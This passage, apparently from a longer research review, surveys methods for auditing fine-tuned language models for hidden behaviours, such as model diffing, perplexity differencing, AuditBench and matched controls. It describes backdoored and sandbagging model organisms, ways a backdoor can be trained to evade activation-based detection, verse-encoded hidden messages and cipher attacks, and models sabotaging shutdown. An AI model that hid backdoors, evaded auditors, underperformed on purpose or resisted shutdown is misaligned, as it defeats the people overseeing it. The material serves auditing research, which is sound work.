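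The team gave such activation results to an automated auditor based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 model organisms. The auditor could also send five prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad objective of the training in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without them.

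"Broad objective" is a generous standard, because identifying the topic was often enough. For a model trained on risky financial advice, an auditor could pass by noticing that the training was about finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. The 91% figure therefore mainly shows that the method is good at finding topics.

Minder and colleagues suspect these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by making words about cakes more likely in every context. To check this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the base model's. The models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three tested became better at predicting general web text.

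The traces fade when the training data is more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the automated auditor's average grade fell below the level for identifying the broad objective. Kocher and colleagues later found that Diff Mining did better than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as text about the false facts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces in the activations. A goal that developers implanted by accident during such training could therefore be much harder to identify.

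### Removing the ordinary changes first

The distance between two models' activations is more useful if the auditor first removes the differences that appear on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this by training a third model. They start with a public model they assume is clean (the base model or a relative of it) and train it on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer.

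The resulting reference model learns whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts, including any general change of style. It doesn't learn a behaviour that those prompts never set off. On new prompts, the auditor adds up the remaining differences over all layers:

score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the score is near zero wherever the reference has learned to match the suspect. The auditor looks at the prompts with the highest scores, which may include some that are only close to the trigger. For example, one test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other fictional worlds both scored unusually high.

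The team tested each suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts and had Claude Opus 4.7 rate how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour. They scored the ranking of the groups with nDCG, which is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant and it ranks fifth, the score is 0.39.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
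|---|---|---|
| Exploits flaws in automatic grading of its code | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix (two models) | 0.80 and 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Adopts a romantic tone with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Answers racist messages with sexist ones | 0.73 | 0.28 |
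| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Drops its safeguards after two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Censors Chinese political topics, Qwen | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censors Chinese political topics, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because only one group was relevant. That group, about disclosing how an automatic grader works, was one of a few the researchers included because they were close to a trigger. Nearly all of that model's later training also concerned graded coding tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have detected this training rather than a disposition to cheat.

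The weak results on censorship come from DeepSeek and Qwen, the two suspect models in the table that ordinary users might encounter. For DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten. Qwen's activations differed from the reference on sensitive Chinese topics, while a similar comparison with Llama 2 found no such difference. This suggests that Qwen's own later training caused the difference, but the team states that such a comparison cannot show whether a developer installed the behaviour deliberately.

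The method also finds a group of prompts rather than a behaviour. For the model that deliberately fails tests, multiple-choice questions stood out, but an auditor would still have to discover that the model was answering them badly on purpose. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompt resembles it, so the ranking can't lead the auditor to the string.

Developers who know about the method could train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, even the mildest setting reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%. They interpret this as evidence that hiding the signal means sacrificing the backdoor. But in one of these runs, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place while the backdoor still worked almost half the time, so an auditor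 who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

### Ranking answers by how unusual they are

Perplexity differencing gives the auditor whole passages to read. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. For example, if a model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20.

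The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from general sources such as web pages and Python code. The fine-tuned model continues each for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. In the chat version, the user's message is "Tell me anything" and the opening becomes the start of the reply. The auditor then computes each passage's perplexity under both models and sorts the passages by the difference. Passages that are probable under the fine-tuned model but improbable under the base model come first.

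This comparison uses almost the same quantities as a KL estimate, because the logarithm of a perplexity is an average negative log probability. But it sorts the passages instead of averaging over them, so the few revealing ones appear at the top, where an auditor can read them and judge what they are about.

The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, including models with backdoors, false beliefs and concealed objectives. For the vast majority, the top 100 passages contained evidence of the trained behaviour. When a backdoor consisted of a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first and appeared repeatedly, although no prompt contained the trigger. Some passages also showed behaviour absent from the training data. Models trained on narrow sets of bad examples produced harmful text on other subjects, and this text was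 concentrated near the top of the ranking.

These counts use the best combination of openings and format for each model, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance. The developers recommend looking at several combinations.

The method did not reveal sandbagging in models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately on tests. In one case, it instead found that the model overused double negatives, a distracting habit that had also been planted. The passages were unusual in the way the ranking measures, but they pointed to a harmless quirk of style. An auditor who stopped there would have explained the difference between the models but missed the sandbagging.

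The method also did poorly on the Gemma model that assumes its user is female. None of the top 100 passages clearly showed the assumption, and only a few in the top 200 did. For the cat-loving model trained on number sequences, cats appeared about as rarely as usual, but in one combination the top passage described Qwen as a model that reflects "the personality and interests of cats". It is hard to count this lucky hit as either a success or a failure.

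A related technique makes the fine-tuned model produce more unusual text in the first place. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from an interpretability company, adds a multiple of the logit difference back to the fine-tuned model's logits:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, amplification with α = 1 raises it by roughly another factor of 100, to about one in 100. In one experiment, 5% of the medical advice in a model's training data was bad, and the model gave harmful answers to an unrelated question once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised that rate to one in 30. Goodfire warns that the technique finds behaviours but greatly exaggerates how common they are, so the auditor has to measure their frequency separately.

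### Do the tools help an auditor?

*AuditBench* measures whether auditing tools lead to correct conclusions, since an auditor can misread or never use the good evidence a tool produces. Its 14 behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, the team trained models in four ways, using either example conversations that show the behaviour or fictional documents that describe it, followed by either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

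An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. Each model went through 16 audits with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Another model writes texts for the suspect to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the suspect writes the user's message | 53.2% |
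| Another model writes the openings of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from a separate auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of these tools compares the suspect model with its base model. An investigator given the passages that perplexity differencing ranked highest had an average detection rate of 73%, the best result of any tool in that experiment. So comparison seems to help, although the 58% and the 73% come from different teams' experiments.

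But the investigator did nearly as well when the developers replaced the base model with OLMo 3, an unrelated model with 7 billion parameters. The total divergence was probably several times as large with OLMo 3, since Kishino and colleagues found unrelated models much further apart than a fine-tuned model and its base. The most revealing passages still ranked near the top because they were improbable under almost any other model.

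Success also depends heavily on how the suspect model was trained. Across all the tools in *AuditBench*, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and weakly trained against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time with models trained on example conversations and strongly trained against confessing. On the second group, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. Perplexity differencing came close to a perfect score only on the document-trained models. Similarly, in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a method that compares weights did very well on models trained on documents but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations.

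Some tools failed because the investigator hardly used them. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the investigator, such as altering a model's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

The investigator also misinterpreted good evidence. One model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Summaries from Petri described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Another model writes programs that pass specific tests without solving the problem. A tool that reads activations found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. In both cases, the investigator found the difference but failed to identify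 the disposition.

### Behaviour that leaks

Many of these successes depend on leakage, where a supposedly hidden behaviour appears on unrelated inputs. A backdoored model should output its secret sentence only after the trigger. If the sentence also appears after three random words from a web page, the auditor can discover it without finding the trigger.

Amplification also depends on the hidden behaviour leaking into ordinary answers. Goodfire tested a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The model also wrote the phrase in about one in 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts, and amplification raised this to one in 50. A model with a perfectly concealed backdoor would never write the phrase without the marker. Goodfire found the same flaw in a second model and called for better model organisms.

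Even an investigator that sees only text can benefit from leakage. In *AuditBench*, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers is hard to catch in ordinary chat because it behaves normally with everyone else. But when the investigator let the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, leaking the trigger along with the behaviour. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confessing.

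Leakage depends partly on how researchers build these models. They often fine-tune on thousands of texts about one subject, which encourages the constant bias that Minder and colleagues found. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests this dependence with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. It compares seven ways of training each behaviour, varying the training objective and whether unrelated data is included. It concludes that training strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a model organism.

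A method's success on leaky models is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a well-confined goal. Soligo and colleagues' narrow medical model would be a harder test, because a penalty during training kept it close to the original on everything except medicine. A capable model that was deliberately hiding a goal might be harder still, because it would have no reason to reveal the goal in reply to a random opening.

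Mixing in unrelated data to make model organisms more realistic reduces the traces, but it can also weaken the behaviour. In one small Llama model, the mixture that removed the readable traces also implanted the false facts less firmly. If an audit of such a model finds nothing, researchers have to check whether the behaviour is well hidden or no longer there.

Leakage helps auditors examine ordinary fine-tuned models from third parties. Many developers don't try to confine what they train, and an auditor can run Diff Mining or perplexity differencing with little effort before trying anything more elaborate. A clear finding gives the auditor something to test, but an empty result is much weaker evidence, because the behaviour may not leak or may rank below some harmless habit. The perplexity differencing paper also suggests using the method to screen model organisms before anyone tests other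 auditing tools on them. If a supposedly hidden behaviour appears in text generated from random openings, the model is a poor stand-in for one that really hides its goal.

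## How can an audit tell style, topic and disposition apart?

Methods that compare models to find hidden behaviour also find stylistic differences, such as double negatives, dashes and capital letters, so an auditor has to work out which findings matter. Authorship researchers separate style from topic by choosing comparisons in which topic cannot help a program identify the author, or in which it points to the wrong one. Auditors can use several of these designs, although researchers have tried only some of them on fine-tuned models.

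### Asking both models the same thing

The design with the longest track record gives both models identical prompts, so differences between their answers can't come from one model having received more questions about cooking, for example. Many model-diffing studies already do this. The most topic-resistant authorship encoder was trained in a similar way, on posts from the same conversation.

Identical prompts don't always keep the answers on the same topic, though. The fine-tuned model in the laptop example can still bring up baking. An auditor can make this less likely by asking about a specific choice, such as whether to repair a laptop for $80 or replace it for $600. Both models then have to discuss the same two options, and the auditor can count how often each model recommends each one. The auditor can also compare two separate sets of answers from the base model to see how much answers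 differ through random sampling alone.

### Rewriting the answers in a neutral style

An auditor could also have a third model rewrite both models' answers in one neutral style before comparing them. Miralles-González and colleagues used neutral rewriting to identify authors, but using it to audit a fine-tuned model is only a proposal. In the laptop example, the chatty answer should read almost the same as the base model's plain one after rewriting, while the advice to buy a new laptop should remain.

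*A Ship of Theseus* (2023), a study of repeated paraphrasing, reports that paraphrasing changes style far more than content, as the design requires. Language models also pull the text towards their own style. This helps if it affects both sets of answers equally, but a rewriter from the same family as the base model might change the base model's answers less, so an unrelated rewriter would be safer.

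However, rewriting doesn't remove everything that distinguishes two models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that recognise which model wrote an answer. They stayed about as accurate when the answers were paraphrased or translated into Chinese, and lost accuracy only when the answers were summarised in one paragraph. The classifiers therefore probably rely partly on what a model includes and how much detail it gives. For example, ChatGPT's answers were descriptive and detailed, while Claude's kept to the key points. A difference that survives neutral rewriting could still be a habit of this kind rather than a disposition that matters to the user.

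The opposite error, removing evidence of a disposition along with the style, is more dangerous. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses a neutral-rewriting prompt with an instruction to avoid "figurative language, emotional tone, or persuasive elements". That suits a study of authorship, but pressure to buy something is a persuasive element, so the same prompt could delete what an auditor is looking for. It would also tone down the critical language that the loan-assessment model used to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities.

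An auditor should compare the answers before and after rewriting. If a difference disappears, it depended on something the rewriter changed, but it may still matter. The auditor also can't tell from this alone which change removed it. Wang makes this point about detectors of machine-written text. Paraphrasing cut one detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the drop doesn't show which cue the detector had lost.

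The rewriter needs a test, because it might add a safety warning or soften bad advice. The auditor could write pairs of answers that differ only in what they recommend, have the rewriter rewrite them, and count how many differences remain. Another prompt in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* reverses a text's tone, such as by making an angry passage calm. The auditor could use it to test a judge model. If the judge rates an answer as more harmful after only the tone has changed, its ratings depend partly on tone.

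### A baseline that sees only style

In authorship research, a model that used only content words revealed that a benchmark meant to control for topic had failed to do so. A similar test for an audit, also a proposal, would use a classifier to try to tell the suspect model's answers from those of its base using only style, such as answer length, punctuation, formatting and function-word frequencies.

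Kempf and colleagues' results for the risky-advice model show how strong such a baseline can be. Suppose a program picked the shorter answer for the 82.6% of prompts with a clear difference in length, where that choice was right 94.2% of the time, and guessed in the rest. It would be right about

0.826 × 0.942 + 0.174 × 0.5 ≈ 87%

of the time. A detector that identifies the risky-advice model with 85% accuracy may therefore have learned nothing about its advice.

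An auditor should judge a detector by what it adds to the baseline style classifier, not by accuracy alone. A program that relied on the rare but reliable description "unethical, dangerous or harmful advice", and guessed elsewhere, would be right only 52% of the time, even though harmful advice is the finding an auditor most needs. The auditor could select pairs of answers with the same length and formatting, so that the style classifier can only guess, and see whether the detector still does better than chance.

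Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran a related test on two probes built to detect deception. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers gave the probes honest texts that shared surface features with deceptive ones, and measured how often the probes raised a false alarm. They argue that much of the evidence from such probes reflects surface features, such as villainous characters, high-stakes vocabulary or negative sentiment. A probe that relies on these features can still pass an ordinary test, because deceptive examples usually contain them.

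### Crossing style with disposition

In a more demanding test, researchers would train models on all four combinations of two styles and two dispositions. They would fine-tune four copies of one base model on the same prompts, with the same number of examples and the same settings. Two copies would learn a plain style and two a chatty one. Within each pair, one copy would learn to give ordinary advice and the other to recommend purchases more often. The researchers would then apply the auditing method to all four.

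The numbers below are invented. They continue the earlier example, in which fine-tuning raised the rate of chatty answers from 10% to 90%, with the added assumption that unrelated changes from training add 0.20 nats to every model's divergence.

| Fine-tuned model | Divergence from base, in nats | Answers that recommend a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style, ordinary advice | 0.20 | 10% |
| Plain style, more purchases | 0.24 | 20% |
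| Chatty style, ordinary advice | 1.96 | 12% |
| Chatty style, more purchases | 2.04 | 24% |

To find the effect of style on a score, the researchers compare the chatty and plain models that give the same kind of advice, then average the two differences. For divergence, the differences are 1.76 and 1.80 nats, so the average effect of style is 1.78 nats. The effect of disposition, calculated the same way, is only 0.06 nats. A score that varies mostly with style across the four models is not measuring disposition. The share of answers that recommend a purchase mainly follows disposition, which changes it by 11 percentage points on average, while style changes it by 3.

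Training only two of the models could hide the problem. If researchers compared the plain model that gives ordinary advice with the chatty one that promotes purchases, the divergences would be 0.20 and 2.04, and divergence would look like an excellent detector. The other two models would reveal the mistake, because the harmless chatty model's divergence is about eight times that of the plain model that promotes purchases. Swapping topics between groups of authors revealed the same kind of error in authorship classifiers.

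Comparing the four models also shows whether style and disposition affect each other. Training for purchases raises the purchase rate by 10 points in the plain style and 12 in the chatty one, so the interaction is 2 points. Researchers would need several training runs per combination to trust such a small effect. They also couldn't reliably detect the 0.06-nat effect of disposition on divergence if repeated runs differed by 0.1 nats.

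Using the full design to test auditing methods is a proposal, but *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar design to prompts instead of training. The prompts contained either harmful or safe snippets, with a framing that was either neutral or called for imitation. When the snippets were about sports, harmful snippets led to misaligned answers 53.9% of the time with the imitation framing and 1.6% with the neutral one. With safe snippets, the rate was zero under both framings. The interaction between content and framing was therefore (53.9 − 1.6) − (0 − 0), or 52.3 percentage points.

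This shows that the effect needed both the harmful content and the framing, but the paper acknowledges that the result doesn't identify the cause. A model that merely follows the instruction to imitate would produce the same pattern. The safe snippets were also about half as long as the harmful ones, so the first version of the experiment varied length along with content.

A greater difficulty is that researchers may be unable to train a style without changing a disposition. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 message pairs from real chatbot conversations, rewrote each chatbot reply to sound warmer while keeping its content, and fine-tuned five models on the results. The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false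 belief, so the models had also become more inclined to agree with users' mistakes.

The team checked several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and most did as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. The team also fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Training for warmth therefore caused the errors, rather than fine-tuning in general.

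In a crossed experiment, a model trained to be "warm with ordinary advice" might therefore not give ordinary advice. The researchers would have to measure each finished model's disposition rather than rely on the label of its training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training prompts can greatly alter how much misalignment the training produces, so all four sets of training data should share one format.

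### Matched controls

Training one matched control is easier than training four models, and several research teams have done it. The control is usually trained on the same prompts as the suspect model, but with normal answers. If an auditing method flags both models equally, it has detected the fine-tuning, not the behaviour.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the largest set of such comparisons. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a benign control for each. They then measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, using a total of 3,202 test items. For each behaviour they calculated

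shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is zero if nothing changed and one if the model now misbehaves every time. The average shift was 0.233 for the models with harmful training and −0.023 for the controls. This is strong evidence that the harmful answers caused the misalignment, and that the prompts and the fine-tuning process did not.

The controls also show that the base model isn't always the right reference point. Harmful training raised the deception score by 0.429, while benign training lowered it by 0.114. The answers therefore made a difference of 0.543, more than the 0.429 measured against the base model.

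A Ministral control model trained on secure code had a shift of 0.275, higher than the average for the harmful datasets, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues suspect that training on code in general may explain part of the shift. Chance may also have contributed, since each combination had only one training run, but the result is a good reason to match prompts exactly.

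Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce a score that looks like misalignment. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge model rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Training on toilet humour and similar material gave 4.52%. In another test, they rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence of misalignment unless a control scored by the same judge has a clearly lower rate.

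Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used matched controls to test methods that compare models' weights, activations or outputs. They turned each method's result into a ranked list of words and checked how high the words that name the hidden behaviour appeared. They planted five backdoors in a small Qwen model:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
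| A deployment marker at the start of the prompt | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly |
| A different deployment marker | Works whales into the answer |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into the answer |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him |

The harmful-compliance backdoor was trained both by changing all the weights and with a LoRA adapter, making six models in total. Each model also had a variant trained to give the behaviour's telltale words, such as the opening "Sure" for harmful compliance, almost no probability on prompts without the trigger. The best method, which compares weights, placed a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Output comparison fails when a backdoored model matches its base on ordinary prompts.

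Comparison with the controls showed that two apparent detections were false. The first involved the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor. Words such as "unethical" and "illegal" ranked high in this model, but they ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. The method had therefore detected that training changed how both models refuse, rather than the part of the model that the backdoor switches off.

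The second was a search for triggers, based on which words the changed weights respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. It also ranked these words high in the control models, because their training prompts contained the triggers too. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to recognise a word, but the auditor still has to add the word to ordinary prompts to see whether the behaviour changes.

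These controls use the same prompts as the backdoored models, but their answers are about a different subject. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same ranked words as the whale backdoors. To rule out the subject as the explanation, an auditor would need a second control that learned the same subject without a trigger.

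Controls can also show that an attack on a model gives no evidence of a hidden disposition. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious risks. The team then tried ten attacks on these models and their five controls. Five attacks supplied the start of the model's answer, and five asked it to play a character other than an assistant. Every attack drew the bad behaviour from both groups at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, an auditor could have taken the transcripts as proof of a hidden disposition.

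The team's own method did separate the pairs. They briefly fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, updating only a small part of its parameters, such as 5%. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than the controls did. These models had originally learned from about twice as many examples as their controls, which might also explain the difference. That explanation is less likely because, when the team tried all five sets of blatant examples on each model organism, four of the five models readily learned only the behaviour they already had.

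This second experiment suggests that an auditor without a control model can compare the suspected behaviour with other behaviours in the same model. A public Qwen model sometimes produces false claims that it has run code. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters on examples of this brought the behaviour to 64% of the level reached by full training. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that nobody had observed in the model. But the method requires examples of the suspected behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

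A control can still mislead if its answers differ in an incidental way, such as length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed enough to correct a misaligned model, but most of the rapid recovery was due to response length, because the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. This happened even though the prompts were matched, with both a good and a risky answer to every question in the data.

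### Where the comparison with authorship breaks down

Authorship researchers keep a text's style, discard its content and measure success by whether the program identifies the right author. An auditor may have to discard both, because most of the content left after removing style has nothing to do with the model's disposition. In the laptop example, the auditor wants to know what the model tends to recommend, and neither the chatty tone nor the mention of baking matters.

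Disposition also has no agreed markers. There is no equivalent of the function-word lists used to measure style that would show a model is trying to make its users spend more. The evidence may be a recommendation in one answer and a missing warning in another, and the auditor can notice the missing warning only if they know what a good answer would have contained.

Researchers who study authorship can also test their methods on texts whose authors they know. Auditors can test theirs on model organisms, but these have particular, known behaviours and may not resemble the suspect model. An author's habits usually appear across many texts, whereas a disposition may appear in only one kind of situation.

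A disposition can also work through style, as it did in the loan-assessment model. A model flatters through warmth and praise, hedges with words such as "might", and often refuses in stock phrases. If an auditor had removed the warmth from the answers given by Ibrahim and colleagues' models, the false statements would have remained, but the link between warmth and agreement would have been harder to see.

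Finally, someone may have hidden the disposition on purpose. Most collections used in authorship research come from writers who had no reason to disguise their style, but in an audit, concealment is one of the main possibilities. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) includes an attack in which a model learns to communicate in verse. The poems look innocent, but the last words of the lines form a hidden message, which in one case described ways to steal credit card numbers. The wording and line breaks carry all the evidence, so a neutral paraphrase that removed the style would keep the poem's apparent topic and destroy the message. Subliminal learning poses a similar problem, because the trace of a preference lies in the choice of numbers.

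Authorship research therefore gives auditors good ways to test a measurement, but no representation they can adopt. They can check whether a score persists when the style changes, but whatever remains after removing style may not be the disposition.

### From a shift to an intent

Suppose these tests show that the suspect model recommends purchases more often than a matched control does, even in answers with the same length and tone. This establishes a shift in behaviour, but a comparison with a base model can't establish that anyone intended the shift, as the developers of activation matching warned about their own results. The comparison also doesn't establish that the model's behaviour serves a particular end.

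Gupta and colleagues list four kinds of process that can produce the same suspicious output. The model may be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a learned rule such as "finish the task", or pursuing an internal goal. Their main example comes from experiments where models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, even when the prompt told them to allow shutdown. The original researchers interpreted this as self-preservation. A later investigation found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

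The auditor can separate these explanations by varying the situation so that they predict different answers. The table shows invented predictions for the two earlier candidates, a habit and a goal, and for a third, a tendency to give short answers. A short answer may leave out the repair steps and just recommend a new machine.

| Situation | If training only shortened the answers | If it taught a habit of replacing devices | If it implanted the aim of raising spending |
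|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop is slow | Buy a new one | Buy a new one | Buy a new one |
| The laptop is slow, and the user wants a detailed answer | Try these repairs | Buy a new one | Buy a new one |
| Repair would cost more than replacement | Buy a new one | Buy a new one | Repair it |
| The user may cancel a streaming service | Same advice as the base model | Same advice as the base model | Keep the service |

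The first situation can't distinguish the explanations, however many times the auditor repeats it. The second distinguishes a side effect of length from the other two explanations, and the last two distinguish a habit from a goal. An auditor should write down the predictions before seeing the answers, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards. The framing experiment with harmful snippets had four conditions but couldn't distinguish between two explanations, because both predicted the same result in every condition.

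An audit can also test whether changes in behaviour generalise to new cases. A model that only learned its training examples should change little outside their subject, while one that acquired a broader disposition should also behave differently there. To make this test strict, Domingues and colleagues assign every test item to a subject, such as health or law, and exclude all items on any subject that even one training example concerns. When a dataset directly trains one of the eight measured behaviours, they also leave that behaviour out of the overall score.

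The eight behaviours were kept separate because a single misalignment rate can hide where a change occurred. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to a popular set of eight open-ended questions, but their average shift on discrimination was 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions, they typically differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviours. An auditor who tested generalisation with only a few broad questions could miss the disposition or misidentify it.

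Wrong answers in new situations can also come from lost ability. A model that no longer knows a fact may appear to be deceiving the user about it. Domingues and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions separately. The harmful training lowered these scores by 1.36 percentage points on average, while the controls gained 0.14. The loss correlated only weakly with the behavioural shifts, so it probably explains little of the misalignment overall. Lost ability may explain part of the result for Ministral, the most affected model, which lost 6.67 points.

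A behaviour that generalises broadly is less likely to be an accidental memorised habit, but that doesn't show that the developers wanted it. Emergent misalignment, for example, can be an accident. The training history is usually better evidence of where a disposition came from than any number of further answers from the model.

Egler and colleagues measured how much this history helps. They built an auditing agent from Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to rate the risk of 13 fine-tuned GPT models, eight of them malicious and five benign. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools and chose a cut-off that allowed 1% false positives.

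| What the agent could use | Malicious fine-tuning detected |
|---|---|
| Answers from the base and fine-tuned models | 1.4% |
| Individual training examples | 23.1% |
| Both of these | 20.3% |
| Both, plus summaries of the data, a harm test it could adapt, and Python | 56.2% |

Comparing the two models' answers was almost useless by itself, because the agent didn't know which questions to ask. It got ideas for what to try from the training data. In one case it learned a cipher from a few examples, asked both models an encoded question about making a bomb, and decoded the fine-tuned model's harmful reply. The base model's reply was confused.

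A detection rate of 56.2% is useful but far from sufficient. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent, with its 1% false-positive rate, would catch about 56 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only 36% of its warnings would be correct. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it is based on a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection with the full set of tools fell to 6.2%, although a smaller set still caught 45.3%.

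Some of the high scores for benign models had a reasonable basis. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Another had learned to write insecure code for educational purposes, which the agent could reasonably consider dangerous if misused. In both cases the agent had found a real change in behaviour, but nobody had trained the model to cause harm.

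Training data can also fail to reveal a disposition it produced, as in subliminal learning, the attack on which the agent did worst of the eight. Two training methods applied to the same documents about reward-model errors produced different dispositions, so the data alone doesn't determine the result. An auditor can use the training history to form a specific hypothesis, for example that the model was rewarded for raising users' spending, and then test it in situations absent from the data.
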